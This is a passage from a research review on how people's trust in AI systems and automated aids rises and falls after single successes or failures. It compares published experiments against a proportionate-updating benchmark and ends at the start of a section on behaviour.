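Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the inference on users with a practical interest in the answers. The website ParentData has a chatbot, Dewey, that matches each question to an answer its staff have already checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives sound advice about something else. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but it is a much more understandable mistake.

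The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which parents had rated the two answers as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. Another 905 people, all parents or hoping to become parents, then read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the understandable mistakes and half saw the strange ones.

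The strange mistakes lowered trust by 75% more than the understandable ones, and lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen the strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. (That is only about 6 people against 15, so the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in trust.)

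Parents in both groups had seen the same number of useless answers, and Dewey's answers were mostly very useful. If a strange answer and an understandable one both come from the same imperfect matching of texts, parents can learn little from the strangeness about how often the matching fails. They might even have reason to mind strange errors less, because a parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once to ignore the answer, but might not notice a plausible mistake. But a user who sees a chatbot make an absurd mistake might reasonably wonder how many less obvious ones it makes.

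Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection an error. Most users know very little about how an AI system works, so what they know about people may be their best guide. Someone who learned about each kind of task separately would avoid being misled by generalisations, but would need far more experience before they could decide anything.

This is a good defence of how users react to a first error. It is weaker when they already have plenty of evidence about the system itself, a situation Dreyfuss and Raux examined in another experiment. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and after each one saw whether the solver they had chosen got it right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would handle ten more problems of each type. The best choice was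 to give the AI only the hard ones.

One group saw the AI presented as a human-like "Morgan", while the other saw it described as a "black box". Even after 60 problems, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both types of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%. Participants saw results only for the solver they picked, so some who relied on Morgan may never have learned how well humans did on the easy problems. These figures come from a second sample of 117 people, who were told which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people who didn't see those labels, the black-box description again made people less likely to give the AI both types, but no more likely to make the best choice.

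## Whether findings of overreaction and underreaction conflict

Some studies report that trust drops steeply after a single failure, while Biswas and colleagues found that people's stated beliefs moved only about half as far as they should have. Both findings can be true of the same person. Suppose a user believes that a system is right 90% of the time, with a prior strength of 4. The proportionate update is a fall of 18 points after a failure and a rise of 2 points after a success. A user who moves half as far falls by 9 points and rises by 1. A researcher who compares the fall with the rise will report that trust is much easier to lose than to gain, while one who compares each change with the proportionate update will report conservatism, meaning that the user updates too little.

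Most of the research on steep falls in trust supports only the claim that a failure changes trust more than a success does, not the claim that it changes trust too much. When a system is usually right, this larger effect is hard to avoid, because trust can stay level only if a few large falls balance many small rises.

### The picture experiment against the benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested whether failures would still change trust more than successes when failures were common. Earlier experiments had included only one or two failures, but some participants in the picture experiment saw 12 in 40 trials. Failures still changed trust more, and the average fall was about three times as large as the average rise.

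Yang and colleagues did not compare these averages with a benchmark, so this comparison is only an illustration. The algorithm was right in about 80% of trials across the three groups. If participants believed that, their trust should have fallen four times as much after a failure as it rose after a success. The actual ratio was slightly lower, which would mean they gave failures slightly too little weight compared with successes.

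That conclusion is fragile, though, because the correct ratio depends on how often users believe the algorithm is right. It is three for a user who believes the algorithm is right 75% of the time. The three groups' final trust scores averaged about 71. If their average belief was also about 71%, the ratio should have been 2.4, and failures would have received slightly too much weight.

The sizes of the changes also depend on the strength of the prior. The table shows the benchmark's average step over trials 2 to 40, with belief held at 80%.

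| Prior strength | Average fall after a failure | Average rise after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| *Observed trust adjustments* | *3.7 to 5.0* | *1.2 to 1.9* |

If participants had a prior strength of 10, they overreacted to failures, but they overreacted to successes by a larger factor. If their prior strength was between 2 and 6, which would be a reasonable range for people who knew only that the algorithm was imperfect, their trust fell by about the right amount after failures. These comparisons assume that one point on the trust slider equals one percentage point of belief. If a change of one percentage point in belief moves the slider by two points, the observed falls amount to only 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points of belief, which would be an underreaction for anyone with a prior strength of 10.

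One result fits the benchmark less well. If participants' beliefs had matched their algorithm's reliability, each success should have raised trust three times as much in the 70% group as in the 90% group, but Yang and colleagues found no significant difference. Participants didn't know the reliability at the start, when changes should be largest, which would have made the difference between groups smaller. Still, their final scores show that they learned to tell a good algorithm from a mediocre one, so some difference should have appeared.

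### Separate weights for successes and failures

Guo and Yang's model, from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offers a more direct way to look for extra weight on failures. With *α* for the tally of successes and *β* for the tally of failures, its rules are:

- predicted trust = *α*/(*α* + *β*);
- after a success, *α* increases by *s*;
- after a failure, *β* increases by *f*.

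If *s* and *f* are both 1, this is the plain count, and the two starting tallies add up to the prior strength. For a system with reliability *r*, predicted trust eventually settles at *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), which equals *r* when the weights are equal. If failures count twice as much as successes, predicted trust in a system that is right 80% of the time settles at 67%.

Once trust has settled, giving failures too much weight lowers trust but does not change how much larger the falls are than the rises. At 67% trust, the plain count would make a fall twice as large as a rise. Doubling the weight of failures makes it four times as large, which is the same ratio that an unbiased user shows at 80%. Researchers looking for this bias should therefore examine the early changes in trust or its final level.

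Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Drones flagged possible threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants rated their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang show the fitted weights only as distributions, in which failures generally weigh more than successes. Given each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted trust with an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. Guo and Yang think their model did better partly because it gives each outcome less weight as experience accumulates, as the proportionate update also requires.

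Chung and Yang (2024) fitted the same model to 130 people and reported the average weights in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*. Participants again looked for threats over 100 trials, with a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. A clustering procedure grouped them by average trust and by how far their ratings strayed from the model's predictions.

| Group | People | Starting tallies (*α*, *β*) | Weight of a success (*s*) | Weight of a failure (*f*) |
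|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bayesian decision makers" | 91 | 232, 128 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| "Disbelievers" | 25 | 72, 335 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| "Oscillators" | 14 | 3.8, 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 177, 155 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

On average, a failure weighs about 1.6 times as much as a success. But in the largest group, 70% of participants, successes weigh slightly more. The disbelievers make up less than a fifth of the sample but account for nearly half of the total weight on failures. An average that seems to show a general human tendency may therefore come mostly from a minority.

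Even the disbelievers may have counted failures correctly. Suppose a user correctly learns that a detector is right two times in three, but thinks this is useless and marks the trust slider at 20 out of 100. The model can fit such low trust after so many successes only with a low starting point or a heavy weight on failures. In the 62% group, only 8 of the detector's 44 "Danger" alerts were correct, so a low score would have been understandable. However, disbelievers weren't significantly more common in that group, which suggests that something about the people mattered too. Unequal weights are good evidence of bias when people report probabilities, but when people rate trust, the weights may only show how they use the slider.

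These figures are also a poor guide to how much a single outcome changes trust. The model uses the starting tallies not only to predict trust but also to set how widely ratings should scatter around the prediction, so people with steady ratings get large tallies. The Bayesian decision makers' tallies add up to 360, so a failure with a weight of 1.88 lowers their predicted trust by only about a third of a point. That small drop isn't good evidence of extreme conservatism, because it partly reflects how steady their ratings were. The oscillators' trust swung dramatically, but the model treats most of the swings as noise. Their weights are therefore tiny, and one failure lowers their predicted trust by about half a point.

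### Differences between people

Another model also suggests that people differ in how they react. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a group of simulated robots searching for survivors. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of 5 points. The researchers fitted separate equations for periods when the robots did better than expected and periods when they did worse. They classed 59% of participants as about equally quick to gain and lose trust, 33% as quick to lose it and slow to gain it, and 8% as the reverse.

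These labels are rough because Williams and colleagues grouped people by how much their earlier trust carried over into later trust during good and bad periods, not by how strongly they responded to performance. In the supposedly symmetrical group, the fitted response to performance was almost three times as strong in bad periods as in good ones. The study gives stronger evidence that people differ than that most of them treat success and failure alike.

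Differences between people also outweigh other factors in a model covering a longer period. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, followed 53 people through five sessions with two days between them. In each session, participants used AI recommendations to judge whether soldiers were present in each of 30 images. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start and after every ten images, and received feedback the next day. Some were told their own score and the AI's, some saw six cases with explanations and the correct answers, and the rest saw only their rank among participants.

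The best model was a decision tree, which predicts a rating through a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. With 12 variables, it explained 70% of the variation in trust. This fell to 52% when each person's starting trust was removed and to 61% when their identity was removed. Removing any other variable lowered it by at most a little over two percentage points, and removing the running difference between the AI's errors and the participant's slightly improved the predictions. That information may not have helped because only some participants saw it.

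We can't use the model to work out how much one outcome matters, because participants gave ratings only after every ten images and learned the results a day later. Fer and colleagues also left out the first session, when ratings varied most and the benchmark predicts the largest changes. Because the model uses each participant's identity, the 70% applies to people whose other ratings were used to fit the model.

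### What might make the studies disagree

Failures were rare in most of the experiments that found steep falls. This alone should make the falls larger, because users who have seen few failures tend to think highly of the system. But it doesn't explain why Biswas and colleagues found changes only half as large as they should have been, because their benchmark already accounts for how rare failures are. They also found the same pattern when they analysed each of their three tasks separately, even the one where the assistant failed only once in ten rounds.

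A more promising explanation is that the studies measured different things. Lee and Moray, Manzey and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues asked participants about trust, whereas Biswas and colleagues calculated their half-size updates from stated probabilities. A trust rating can reasonably fall because a failure had bad consequences or was annoying, even if the user's estimate of the system's reliability hardly changes. Some existing data could help to test this. Biswas and colleagues also asked about trust after every round, though only on a five-point scale, and participants in the drone experiment that Guo and Yang analysed rated both their trust in the drones and the drones' reliability.

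Averages may also combine people who react strongly with people who don't react. In Biswas and colleagues' reanalysis, most reports didn't change. The plain count best described only 6 of the 656 sequences of reports that they classified, although ten rounds are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that result. The average in the picture experiment may hide a similar mixture, because the falls after wrong advice varied widely between people.

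Research on beliefs in general suggests another possibility, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, presented 500 people with two equally likely possibilities, then gave them a signal pointing to one. When the signal was right less than 60% of the time, people became too confident in it. When it was right at least two-thirds of the time, they weren't confident enough. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at about 64%.

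Suppose a user is unsure whether a system is right 80% or 70% of the time. A success is only 1.14 times as likely from the better system, so it is as informative as a signal that is right 53% of the time. A failure is 1.5 times as likely from the worse system, so it is as informative as a signal that is right 60% of the time. According to Augenblick and colleagues' fitted formula, the user would treat the success as about 40% stronger evidence than it is, and the failure as about 10% stronger. But if the two possibilities are 95% and 50%, a failure is 10 times as likely from the worse system, and by the same formula the user would treat it as only about 5 times as likely.

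This would make people overreact most to outcomes that reveal little, which is almost the opposite of the idea that dramatic failures cause overreaction. It fits the picture experiment fairly well if participants had a prior strength of 10, because their rises then exceeded the benchmark by a larger factor than their falls. It explains the half-size updates less well, since one answer from an assistant is usually weak evidence of its accuracy. Augenblick and colleagues also told people how informative each signal was, whereas users of an AI system have to work that out.

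### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Biswas and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary how people report their beliefs and reward them for reporting small changes. A stronger test would also control what people know beforehand. Researchers could tell one group that a system got 8 out of 10 randomly chosen test cases right, then show them the system getting another case wrong. They could tell a second group that it got 8 out of 11 right. Both groups would have the same evidence, so they should trust the system equally. If the first group trusted it less than the second, they would have overreacted to the failure, and if they trusted it more, they would have underreacted. Researchers could tell which had happened without knowing how the trust slider relates to belief. A matching pair of groups could test reactions to a success.

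To see whether the type of rating matters, researchers could ask some people in each group how much they trust the system and others how likely it is to succeed. If seeing a failure lowered trust too far but lowered the stated probabilities by the right amount, the apparent conflict would come largely from asking different questions. To test whether rare failures have a special effect, researchers could repeat the comparison with a system that succeeded in 95 of 100 cases and one that succeeded in 60 of 100.

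Researchers should ask half of the people who see the failure for a rating only afterward. These people would have no earlier answer to repeat, so if their average rating after the failure was lower than that of people who were also asked beforehand, the earlier question would explain at least some of the unchanged ratings. With enough participants, researchers could also use the spread of ratings to tell whether a small average change came from many people changing their ratings a little or a few people changing them a lot.

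## How long the effect of one outcome lasts and how far it spreads

How much one outcome matters depends on how long its effect lasts and on whether it changes how much the user trusts the system on other tasks, or trusts other systems. A doctor who stops trusting the cancer-risk system for an afternoon loses little, but one who still avoids it a year later, or who avoids every AI tool in the hospital, may miss a lot of good advice.

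The plain count of right and wrong answers also gives a benchmark for duration. Take two users with a prior strength of 10 who see the same cases, except that the system gets the first case wrong for one of them and right for the other. After *t* cases, their beliefs should differ by 1/(10 + *t*). That is 9.1 percentage points after one case, 5 after ten, 2 after 40 and 0.9 after 100. The failure never stops counting, but later cases dilute it. When it happens makes no difference to where the user ends up, because 13 successes and one failure produce the same belief in any order. (As before, this assumes that the system's reliability is fixed.)

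The equation that Lee and Moray fitted to trust in their pasteurising plant implies a much faster recovery. Leaving aside any lost output, the largest pump fault lowers trust by almost three points at once, but trust is only half a point below its earlier level on the next trial, and less than a tenth of a point below it three trials after that. An equation of this form could hardly show anything but a fast recovery, because it multiplies the remaining loss by 0.57 on every trial. Trust recovered far more slowly among the students in Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment.

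### Early and late errors

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the timing of an error affects trust. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous, on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. For the rest, it made none. The mistakes were severe or mild, based on 117 other people's ratings of the images. There were 16 groups of about 23 people, and each person rated their trust once, at the end, from 1 to 5.

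Everyone who saw a mistake had seen the same number of mistakes by the time they gave their rating, so timing would not matter if they judged by the count alone. Timing by itself made little difference, with trust averaging 3.11 after an early mistake and 3.01 after a late one. But when the mistake came on the last image, trust was 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild.

The effect was clearest in the military groups. People who saw a severe mistake last gave ratings 0.81 to 0.85 points lower than people who saw no mistakes, and 0.91 points lower than people who saw a mild mistake last. The experiment therefore did not detect a drop in ratings from a mild mistake at the end.

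Freel and colleagues found no significant differences among the social media groups, and they conclude that late, severe errors do most harm when the stakes are high. The evidence that the stakes matter is weak, because context made no significant difference overall. In the social media groups, trust was 0.28 or 0.55 points lower after a late, severe error, depending on which of the two error-free groups is used for comparison. Those two error-free groups differed from each other by 0.27 points, which shows how much ratings can vary in groups this small.

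It is also uncertain whether the severe mistake did more damage because it came late. The best test compares people who saw a severe mistake first with people who saw one last, but the researchers don't list this difference among the significant ones. When they left out the error-free groups, the interaction between timing and severity fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.08).

If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is *recency bias*, which means giving the latest events more weight than they deserve. A mild mistake on the last image didn't lower trust, which counts against another explanation, that users suspected the system had just broken. Participants' comments fit the idea that later successes can outweigh an early error. One who saw a mistake on the first image wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Participants in the military groups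 were less forgiving of severe early mistakes, and some remained wary after 13 correct answers.

The 2021 housing study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Tolmeijer and colleagues had 201 people search for housing in three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches and could ask a system which of 12 houses met all the requirements. The system's suggestions within a session were either both right or both wrong, and the researchers used all eight possible sequences of good and bad sessions.

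People who got good advice only in the first session had higher average trust than people who got it only in the last session (*p* = 0.013). Their average trust was about the same as that of people who got good advice in both of the last two sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions are highly influential.

However, they compared the groups on the average of all three ratings, which favours early successes because a good first session can raise all three ratings and a good last session can raise only one. The table shows the plain count's results for a user who starts at 50% with a prior strength of 2 and sees two suggestions per session.

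| Sessions with good advice | Belief after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 75% | 50% | 38% | 54% |
| Last only | 25% | 17% | 38% | 26% |
| First two | 75% | 83% | 63% | 74% |
| Last two | 25% | 50% | 63% | 46% |

A user who gave every suggestion equal weight would end at 38% whether the good session came first or last, but would average 54% if it came first and 26% if it came last. This user would also average about the same with one good session at the start as with two at the end, as participants did. So these results don't show that people gave the first session extra weight. To test that, researchers would have to compare the final ratings.

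The groups with only one bad session are closer to the case of a single failure, and in those groups the order of the sessions made no significant difference to average trust. The plain count predicts a gap of 28 points between having the bad session last and having it first, so if anything, people recovered from a bad first session faster than it predicts. When the bad session came first, trust rose after each of the two good sessions that followed. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that the system may have seemed to be learning, which would be a good reason to discount its early mistakes.

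Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from when the researchers asked for ratings. Freel and colleagues asked minutes after the last image, when a late mistake was fresh in people's minds. Tolmeijer and colleagues averaged three ratings taken over most of a week, so a late mistake could affect only one of them.

The house hunters could also check a suggestion against the requirements before submitting it, so they had less need to rely on the system's past record. Among those who got bad advice in the first two sessions, 63% still consulted the system in the third. Its suggestions were now correct, and about 70% of those who looked at them submitted them.

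### Recovery after a bad start

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reports an experiment that tracked how people used advice after one bad forecast. Eighty-seven people played the manager of a flood protection organisation, deciding how high to stack sandbags. In each of ten rounds, they forecast a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own and learned the actual level. Some thought the adviser was an algorithm and others a human expert, but the forecasts were identical. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

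The weight of advice changed by about the same amount in both groups from the first round to the second, although the researchers had expected people to turn away from the algorithm more sharply than from the expert. Between the second round and the tenth, it rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for people's initial expectations. These differences are large compared with the average weight of 0.36, but they are imprecise. The larger one is barely statistically significant, and both depend on people's behaviour in only two rounds.

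Everyone in this experiment received the bad forecast, so we can't tell how much of the later increase was recovery from the error and how much was people learning that the adviser was good. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods. Anyone who took that record seriously had a fairly strong prior, so one bad forecast shouldn't have changed their opinion much.

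In two studies reported in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days outside the laboratory. When the advice they received continued to be inaccurate, they used it less if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human. The researchers describe this penalty as strong at first and fading over time, following a logarithmic curve.

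A fading effect doesn't necessarily mean that people have forgiven the algorithm. On a logarithmic curve, their use of its advice changes as much between the first day and the second as between the ninth and the eighteenth. It changes quickly at first and then settles, but it need not return to its earlier level. Chacon and colleagues conclude that inaccurate algorithms are more likely than equally inaccurate humans to get a bad reputation. Proportionate updating also slows down over time, but that doesn't explain why people were harsher on algorithms.

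The two studies' findings are compatible if people treat one early error as an outlier when good advice follows it, but hold repeated errors against an algorithm more than against a human. The studies also differ in many other ways, including the task and the length of time. A failure may also have no visible effect on trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust in a robot fell after a block of trials without errors, then rose after a block with failures and rose again later. Growing familiarity with the robot may have outweighed the effect of the failures.

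A system that starts out unreliable and then improves is a harder test of whether trust recovers. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust declined in both groups. It rose only in a third group, whose aid improved from 70% to 100%. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to regain once people have used an unreliable system.

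But participants never learned whether the aid was right, so they could not easily see it improve. A person who is right 70% of the time without help would agree with a 50% reliable aid on 25 of 50 trials, and with a perfect one on 35. Each 10-point improvement in reliability would add only two agreements. Some participants could have missed that, although those whose aid started at 70% reliability evidently noticed something.

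Two follow-up experiments used nearly the same task, with 80 people in each. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Neither group's trust changed significantly, and the groups did not differ. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), participants saw the correct answer after every trial. Those who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed significantly as the reliability of its aid changed.

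The last result is the best evidence here for a lasting first impression. After three blocks, a user who counted every answer equally would estimate the declining aid's reliability at 90% and the improving aid's at 60%. By the end, both estimates would be 75%. A user who noticed that reliability was changing would trust the improving aid more in the last three blocks, when it was the more reliable of the two. Participants had all the information they needed to respond in either way, but they did neither.

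There are two reasons for caution. The test that Holland and Neyedli report has 452 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations behind it), far too many for a comparison between two groups totaling 80 people. It may have treated each person's ratings in different blocks as if they came from different people, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it was. Also, three nearly identical experiments produced three different patterns, and the only consistent result was that trust didn't rise among people whose aid began at 50%. However, fifty trials with an aid no better than a coin toss are a very bad start, and one early failure may be much easier to overcome.

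### From one task to the next

People use a single AI system for many jobs, so a failure at one could lower their expectations for the rest. Biswas and colleagues tested this in the experiment where they found half-size updates. Its simulated assistant helped with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. If a person's belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief for the next was 3.0 points higher in the main model and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one.

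If these figures measure cause and effect, a single outcome has only a small effect on later tasks. An extra failure that leaves a user's belief 5 points lower at the end of one task would lower their starting belief by about 2 points on the next task, and by less than a point on the one after that. Bad performance throughout a task would have a larger effect. If it left the user's belief 40 points lower than a good performance would have, their belief would start 12 to 17 points lower on the next task.

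But some of the link may come from differences between people. Someone who is generally optimistic about AI will tend to give high ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if nothing carries over. In the same experiment, starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation. The main model includes a separate baseline for each person, but with only two observations per person, it can't fully separate optimism from carry-over. Biswas and colleagues checked that knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't explain the link, but they don't mention a similar check for general trust.

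The assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting beliefs about the next, as long as the researchers left people's reported beliefs out of the statistical model. This result is more convincing because the researchers set the accuracy of each task and randomised the task order, so an optimistic temperament can't explain it. Once they included reported beliefs, accuracy added no predictive power, which makes sense if the assistant's record affects expectations only by changing what people think of it.

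Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, arguing that the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. This standard seems too strict. Participants thought they were working with one assistant, and they couldn't have known that the researchers had scripted its accuracy separately for each task. A real system's errors often have common causes. A system that can't open attached files will fail at every task that depends on them, and one that makes up facts when it has none may do so in a travel plan as readily as in a history essay.

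How much trust should carry over from one task to another depends on how closely reliability on the two tasks is correlated. Suppose that AI systems vary equally in reliability on both tasks, with a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that reliability on one task is no help in predicting reliability on the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. The best linear estimate for the second task then changes by *ρ* points for each point of change on the first. Carrying over 3 or 4 points in 10 is therefore right if the correlation is 0.3 or 0.4. It is too much if the tasks draw on separate abilities and too little if they are almost the same.

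Because of the experiment's design, carry-over could only look like a mistake. There were only three tasks, each with a different accuracy, so the task after the worst one was always better and the task after the best one was always worse. On average, each additional 10 points of accuracy on one task meant 5 points less on the next. Someone who knew this would have expected less after an accurate task and more after an inaccurate one, but people starting a new task with a real assistant have no reason to expect such a pattern.

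### From one system to others

Users may also hold one system's failure against other systems. Biswas and colleagues describe two experiments that found this. In the first, Richardson and colleagues had people work with several algorithms on prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones. The researchers attribute this "one bad apple" effect partly to a loss of confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

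In the second experiment, Manoli and colleagues had people watch either an AI system or a human behave harmfully in a simulated task. People who watched the AI extended their distrust and moral concern to AI systems in general, more strongly than people who watched the human extended theirs to other humans. Because the experiment tested harmful conduct, it is only indirect evidence about what happens after wrong advice.

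People judge AI systems by one another more than they judge people by one another, which may be partly justified because most adults have dealt with thousands of people and only a few AI systems. Suppose a user has tried ten systems that were right 85% of the time on average, and an eleventh is right only half the time. Their estimate for the next unfamiliar system should fall to about 82%. If they had instead dealt with a thousand people with the same average, one more who was right half the time should hardly change what they expect of the next person.

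This argument supports only a small change in how much a user trusts other AI systems. However many times the eleventh system fails, it is only one system out of eleven, so its failures should lower the user's trust in it much more than their trust in the others. Giving up on every AI system because one kept making mistakes would be an overreaction unless the user had almost no experience with others.

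AI systems can also be more alike than people are. Two chatbots with different names may run on the same model, and a failure that comes from the model is evidence about both. If two colleagues use the same version of a diagnostic aid, one colleague's bad experience should affect the other's trust about as much as a bad experience of their own would. Systems from different companies, with different training and tasks, have much less in common. The algorithms in Richardson and colleagues' experiment were unrelated, so participants had less reason to judge one by another than users of closely related products would.

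### When the model has been replaced

An old failure is weak evidence of how well a system works now if the company has since replaced its model. This is a bigger problem for AI than for pumps, because AI has been improving so quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

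A manager who gave the best agent ten such projects in October 2025 had a more than three in four chance of seeing all ten fail. After ten failures, a manager who started from 50% with a prior strength of 2 should have put the success rate at 1 in 12, or about 8%, which was reasonable at the time. If a later agent succeeded 40% of the time and the manager added its results to the old ones, the estimate would take about 26 more projects to reach even 30%. A colleague who started afresh with the new agent would estimate about 42% after ten projects.

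Throwing out all the old evidence can also be a mistake, because a new model may share some of its predecessor's weaknesses. A compromise is to count each old case as a fraction of a new one. If the manager counts each of the ten failures as a fifth of a case, they add up to two, and the estimate for the new agent starts at 25%. The right fraction depends on how much has changed. Users often can't tell, because a product may keep its name and appearance when the model behind it changes.

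People may not adjust their trust to a change in reliability without help. Holland and Neyedli's participants saw the correct answer after every trial, yet their trust did not follow large changes in the aid's reliability. If users of real products behave the same way, those who gave up on an early version will be slow to notice that the current one is better.

Old successes go out of date as well. Suppose a doctor believes that the cancer-risk system is right 90% of the time, with a prior strength of 200. One failure should lower that belief by less than half a percentage point. If the company then replaces the model, and the doctor counts each old case as a fifth of a new one, the prior strength drops to 40. The next failure should lower the belief by 2.2 points, almost five times as much as before the update.

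## Whether trust, perceived dependability and behaviour move together

After Brian's diagnosis, his doctor might trust the cancer-risk system less but still consider it just as dependable. Or the doctor might think worse of it in every way but keep following its advice because there is nothing better to use. A lower trust rating could therefore mean a lower opinion of what the system can do, a change in what the doctor does next, both, or neither.

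### Trust and perceived dependability

Very few experiments measure trust and perceived dependability separately after a single success or failure. Naderi and colleagues' building-site experiment comes close, because its questionnaire covered several qualities after each event. The robot's apology restored scores for warmth more than those for competence and consistency. Biswas and colleagues collected more suitable data by asking about trust and about relying on the assistant after every round, but none of their five hypotheses compares the two answers. Most of the other evidence comes from ratings at the end of a session.

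In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had 120 people, half aged 18 to 24 and half 65 to 75, drive a simulated farm vehicle for an hour while a collision-avoidance system warned them about deer. They also had to keep a drifting square inside a box. They could hold down a key to look outside and check for deer, but they couldn't control the square while they did. The system was right in 229 of 240 fifteen-second periods. Its 11 errors came in the first half hour, in the second, or throughout, depending on the participant. Ten of the errors were false alarms for half of the participants and missed deer for the other half.

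At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, said how far they could count on the system to do its job, and estimated its reliability as a percentage. The question about counting on the system is the closest to perceived dependability, but Sanchez gives no separate results for it, so the percentage has to be used instead. The last row of the table comes from a smaller experiment that compared 20 people who had operated farm vehicles with 20 of the younger adults.

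| | Trust | Estimated reliability | Looking outside to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors late, not early | Lower | Lower, but only among older adults | No clear difference overall |
| Missed deer, not false alarms | Lower | No clear difference | More in quiet periods, less during alarms |
| Farming experience | No clear difference | No clear difference | More during alarms |

The timing of errors accounted for about 30% of the variation in trust, after allowing for the other factors, and about 15% of the variation in estimated reliability. Everyone saw the same number of errors, but in the last half hour the system was right in 109 of 120 periods for people who saw late errors and in all 120 for people who saw early ones. Anyone who thought its reliability had changed therefore had some reason to rate it differently.

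The type of error affected trust but had no clear effect on estimated reliability. People could guard against false alarms by checking only when an alarm sounded, which was about a quarter of the time. To guard against missed deer, they had to keep checking the rest of the time, and they also made more mistakes in avoiding deer. A system that missed deer was therefore less useful than one that raised the same number of false alarms, so someone could reasonably be less willing to depend on it while thinking it was right just as often.

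Trust and estimated reliability had a correlation of 0.54 across all 120 people. Sanchez describes the relationship as non-significant in the discussion, but it is significant in both the results chapter and the table of correlations. Answers to single questions are noisy, which lowers the correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger.

A more recent pilot study may be less informative than its conclusion implies. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people solve puzzles with a talking robot. One version of the robot offered help and encouragement when people seemed stuck, while the other mostly answered questions. Afterwards, participants filled in two questionnaires. One was mainly about their experience of the robot, including whether its movements made them uneasy. In the other, they judged its performance, for example by estimating what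 percentage of the time it was reliable.

In 5 of the 29 sessions, the robot's speech recognition failed so badly that conversation broke down. Among the other 24 people, those with the supportive robot scored it 67 out of 100 on the trust questionnaire and 77 on the reliability questionnaire, compared with 39 and 59 for the other robot. Heron and Lau conclude that communication problems affected feelings of trust more than judgements of reliability. As more of the conversation failed, the supportive robot's advantage shrank more on the trust questionnaire (estimated effect −6.0, 95% interval −23.0 to 10.9) than on the reliability questionnaire (−1.1, 95% interval −18.9 to 16.3), but the intervals are wide enough that the data are compatible with no difference. Adding back the five failed sessions roughly halved the supportive robot's advantage on both questionnaires.

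It is clearer that the robot's manner affected both kinds of rating. People with the supportive robot also judged it more reliable, although overall puzzle accuracy hardly differed between the groups (66% and 60%). They may have been partly right, because on the one puzzle that required the robot's help, 9 of 14 people succeeded with the supportive version and 3 of 10 with the other, but groups this small could differ that much by chance. People gave these ratings after a whole session, so the ratings can't show whether one failure would affect feelings and judgements differently.

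### From ratings to behaviour

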